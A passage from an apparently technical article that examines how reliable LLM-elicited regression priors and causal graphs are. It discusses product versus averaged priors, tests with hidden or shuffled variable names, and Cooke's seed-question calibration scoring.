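| 1 | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.99 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.66 | 3.0 standard deviations |
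| 20 | 0.067 | 0.27 to 0.53 | 6.0 standard deviations |

A single reply leaves it possible that the variable has no effect. The product of 20 replies practically rules that out, although the other 19 added no information. Under the crossover formula for regression priors, with a noise variance of 1, the prior from a single reply improves the estimate at every sample size because its squared error of 0.16 is less than twice its variance of 0.09. The product makes the estimate worse once there are seven or more observations.

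Averaging the distributions avoids the false certainty. The averaged distribution's variance is the mean of the individual variances plus the variance of the centers, so 20 identical priors give back the same prior, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the centers differ, the result is wider. The average is still centered on 0.4, so it is no more accurate than one reply.

The same happened with real replies. As Zou and Liu multiplied together more of Gemini's 20 priors on the diabetes data, coverage (the share of true coefficients inside the 90% intervals) fell from 76% to 10%. On the semi-artificial California data it fell from 42% to zero. Averaging the priors instead kept coverage roughly constant. A more elaborate method tries to estimate a separate bias for each company's model. With replies from only one company, its coverage on the diabetes data also fell, from 64% to 12%. It could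 do better with more companies, but no method that uses only the replies can detect a bias they all share.

In the stress test with 20 observations, the product of six priors from both models had a log-loss 0.111 higher than the standard normal prior. With 100 observations, the gap widened to 0.138 because the estimates improved under the standard normal prior, while the narrow product held them in place. When the priors were averaged instead of multiplied, the gap shrank from 0.046 with 20 observations to 0.028 with 100.

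Multiplying doesn't always hurt predictions. With 50 observations from the diabetes data, it predicted slightly better than averaging. With 20 rows of the real California data, its average prediction error was 1.09, compared with 2.00 for averaging, probably because a prior that the data barely shift also prevents wild predictions for extreme districts. But its intervals contained only 40% of the true coefficients, so they would have misled an analyst trying to interpret the coefficients.

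### Methods that rely on agreement

Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, describe a method called Tree-Query that depends heavily on independent errors. For each pair of variables, it puts a short series of yes-or-no questions to a panel of "experts", covering whether the two variables are related, whether a hidden third variable affects both, and which one is the cause. The panel decides each question by majority vote. If each expert is wrong with probability $\alpha<0.5$, and there are $m$ experts and $M$ questions, the probability of a correct result is at least

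$$1-M\,e^{-2m(0.5-\alpha)^2}.$$

With four questions and experts who are wrong 20% of the time, 25 experts are enough to guarantee 95%. The bound approaches 100% as the panel grows.

The proof assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but the paper states only that they are approximately independent. The experts are role descriptions in prompts, such as a specialist in statistical independence or in interventions, and the paper lists a single base model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for each reported run. Selby and colleagues found that assigning a model different specialties did not noticeably change its priors. If 25 roles share every error, they are only as accurate as one expert. Their probability of getting four questions right is then $0.8^4$, or 41%, assuming that errors on different questions are unrelated.

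With Qwen2.5-7B, the graph proposed by Tree-Query needed 31 changes to match the true one, compared with 52 for asking about each pair in a single prompt. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vote, so the improvement may come from breaking a hard question into simpler ones.

The method also tests each answer by having the model argue for the opposite conclusion and then asking the experts again. An answer gets high confidence if the experts agreed at first and kept their answer after the counterarguments. This can expose answers that change easily, but a false answer that stays the same every time also gets high confidence.

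Using different models is a more serious attempt at independence. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Qwen3-14B extracted links from a textbook, and two models from different developers, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, checked them. Both checkers approved 6,157 of the 8,000 links.

The more errors the two checkers share, the more false links get through. Suppose 1,600 of the 8,000 links were false and each checker approved 20% of those. With independent errors, both would approve 64 false links, or about 1% of the approved total. If the checkers made exactly the same mistakes, both would approve 320, or about 5%. The number of links they rejected doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. A researcher could find out by having a person check a random sample of the approved links.

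### Hiding the variable names

Checking whether answers agree only compares a source with itself or with similar sources. A control question tests the source against an answer the analyst already knows. Hu and colleagues' random gene sets were control questions, because the right answer was that the genes have no common function.

Zou and Liu built a control question by renaming the variables "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and replacing the description of the dataset with an empty phrase. A source with no information about the variables should then give a prior centered on zero. Claude gave the standard normal prior every time. Gemini gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems in the audit, usually with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.5.

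Because these standard deviations are smaller than 1, Gemini's nameless prior can beat the standard normal prior without any knowledge of the subject. A fair test of what the names contribute therefore compares Gemini's priors with and without them. On the New York house sales, the names lowered the prediction error by 5.7% with 20 training rows.

The zero answers were appropriate, but they depended on the prompt. When Zou and Liu forbade zero as a default, Gemini filled in the prior means according to their position. The first mean was always positive, the second was negative 94% of the time, the third was positive 95% of the time and the fourth was negative 83% of the time, with sizes that shrank from about 0.20. The signs matched the true ones 52% of the time on average, about the rate expected by chance. On 20 of 26 regression problems, these invented priors predicted worse than the best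 classical prior. An analyst whose prompt rules out "I don't know" may get numbers like these for a real but unfamiliar variable, with no sign that they were invented.

Hiding the names can't show whether the model relies on their meaning or on a table of coefficients it has seen for the same dataset, because the model can't use either without the names.

### Shuffling the descriptions

Another test keeps the descriptions but attaches them to the wrong variables. A model that uses the descriptions should change its answers to match, while one that has memorized each column's coefficient should not. Zou and Liu tried this on the New York sales, with neutral column names. In a pilot with one shuffle, Gemini's new answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its earlier answers for the same descriptions, but only 0.14 with those for the same columns. In all 20 new shuffles that followed, the answers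 matched the descriptions more closely than the columns. If the model had ignored the descriptions, the chance of that would have been about one in a million.

As expected, the shuffled priors were also harmful. In one shuffled version, the displacement rose from 0.45 to 1.09, and predictions were 10% worse than with the standard normal prior.

Zou and Liu got a different result when they kept the original column names and shuffled only the descriptions on all 28 problems. On 17 of them, Gemini's answers hardly changed, because it relied on the names. In a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the columns are called X1 to X8, so Gemini had to rely on the descriptions and matched its answers to the wrong columns. In the worst shuffle, the prior was 53% worse than the standard normal.

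A researcher who shuffles only the descriptions could therefore mistake reliance on names for memorization. The experiment also suggests that if a dataset has a misleading column name but a correct description, the model may rely on the name.

A clear pass shows that the model's answers depend on the content of the descriptions, but the model could pass by recalling a fact for each phrase, such as that larger houses cost more. In elicitation, the analyst often wants that kind of fact. Zou and Liu also point out that the neutral-name test covered only one subject and one model.

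### Answers that follow from a formula

To separate reasoning from recall, Zou and Liu used the three problems whose formulas they left out of the prompts. These cover the pressure drop in a pipe, the speed at which particles sink in a fluid, and a standard cost function from economics. An analyst can calculate the coefficients, but no text contains them.

The pipe problem shows how this works. For turbulent flow in a smooth pipe, a textbook formula known as the Blasius correlation implies that the pressure drop $\Delta p$ satisfies

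$$\log\Delta p = c+\log L+0.75\log d+0.25\log\mu+1.75\log v-1.25\log D,$$

where $L$ is the length of the pipe, $D$ its diameter, and $d$, $\mu$ and $v$ are the density, viscosity and speed of the fluid. The effect of a standardized variable also depends on how much that variable varies. Since the researchers chose the ranges themselves, the correct coefficients were new even though the formula was old.

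Gemini's prior means correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the calculated coefficients, and all the signs and zeros were right. But the displacement was 0.37 to 0.58, so the magnitudes were far off. The advantage in prediction was gone by 50 observations. Zou and Liu conclude that the model can reason about signs and zeros but not about magnitudes.

Even that may overstate how much the model reasoned. It could not have memorized the coefficients, but it may have remembered the formula. It may not have needed the formula to get the directions right, since anyone who has used a garden hose knows that pushing water faster takes more pressure. Getting the sizes right requires a calculation, and the model did poorly on them. The test shows that the model can apply general knowledge to a problem it hasn't seen, which helps in deciding the likely direction of an effect, but not that it can predict the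 size of an effect when there is no formula.

### Renamed variables in causal graphs

GPT-4 reconstructed a few standard causal graphs perfectly, which shows why tests on public graphs need controls for memorization. *DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) used several such controls. In its method, GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, a program compares the draft with independence tests on the data, and the model revises the draft.

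The researchers first asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from the paper behind each benchmark, and then to name the paper from the list of variables. It failed both tasks, inventing the rest of the sentences and sometimes naming the wrong paper. This is weak evidence, because a model may remember the relationships a paper reports even if it fails to quote the paper.

KaPatel and colleagues next tested the model on a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables. The published graph labels the variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on, so they gave the model only those labels, without descriptions. F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07, which they take as strong evidence that the model had not memorized the graph. But a model that had memorized it would still have to recognize the plant from a list of numbered labels. The drop shows that the descriptions matter. It is much weaker evidence against memorization,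 because the descriptions might prompt the model to recall the graph.

The test on weather and IT data is more convincing. The researchers gave the variables neutral names, heavily reworded the descriptions and left out the dataset names. On Fluxnet2015, a dataset of six weather variables, F1 was 0.75 before these changes and 0.79 after. It also stayed high on most of the IT monitoring datasets. It fell on two versions of data from a messaging system, from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49, though the first drop is small compared with the variation between runs.

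The model evidently didn't need the original wording, so it is less likely to have simply recalled the published page. It could still have recognized the variables from their meaning, since a careful description of how dry the air is suggests the same quantity however it is worded. The final F1 also depends partly on the independence tests, so it doesn't measure the model's knowledge alone. The reference graph for Fluxnet2015 came from one expert, so a high score shows agreement with that expert.

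KaPatel and colleagues ran their method ten times per dataset, because the graphs varied even with the temperature at zero. They plan to keep only the arrows that appear in most runs. This should make the graphs more stable, but it would also keep any wrong arrow that appears in every run.

### Cooke's seed questions

Control questions like these test what an answer depends on. Roger Cooke's method for combining the judgments of human experts, described in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by performance and tests whether their stated uncertainty matches reality. The experts answer seed questions from their own field, for which only the analyst knows the true values. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

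These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $p_i$ are these expected shares and $s_i$ the observed shares over $N$ questions, Cooke calculates

$$R = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\log\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an $R$ at least this large by chance, which he approximates with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, an expert scores 1 if the true values fall in the four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. If 5 true values fall in each range, half of them lie outside the expert's 90% intervals, $R$ is 20.4 and the score is about 0.0001.

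Cooke weights each expert by this calibration score multiplied by a measure of how informative the expert's intervals are, so very wide intervals reduce the weight. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff gets a weight of zero. The combined answer is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, not their product, so twenty experts with identical opinions produce the same distribution as one of them.

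Seed questions can detect consistent errors, which repetition can't, because they compare each expert's answers with the truth. If all the experts underestimate the same quantities, they all get poor scores, however well they agree. The same test would be easy to run on a language model, which can answer hundreds of seed questions, whereas human experts usually answer only about a dozen. The models that Hobor and colleagues tested would have scored close to zero, since their 95% intervals contained at most 44% of the true values.

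Seed questions put to a model have the same two weaknesses as the calibration questions used to widen intervals. The model may have seen the answers in training, and the questions may not resemble the ones the analyst needs answered. In Zou and Liu's audit, Claude's stated 90% intervals contained 9 of the 10 true coefficients for diabetes progression but 4 of 10 for breast cancer. An analyst who used the diabetes coefficients as seed questions would have trusted the model's breast cancer intervals far too much.
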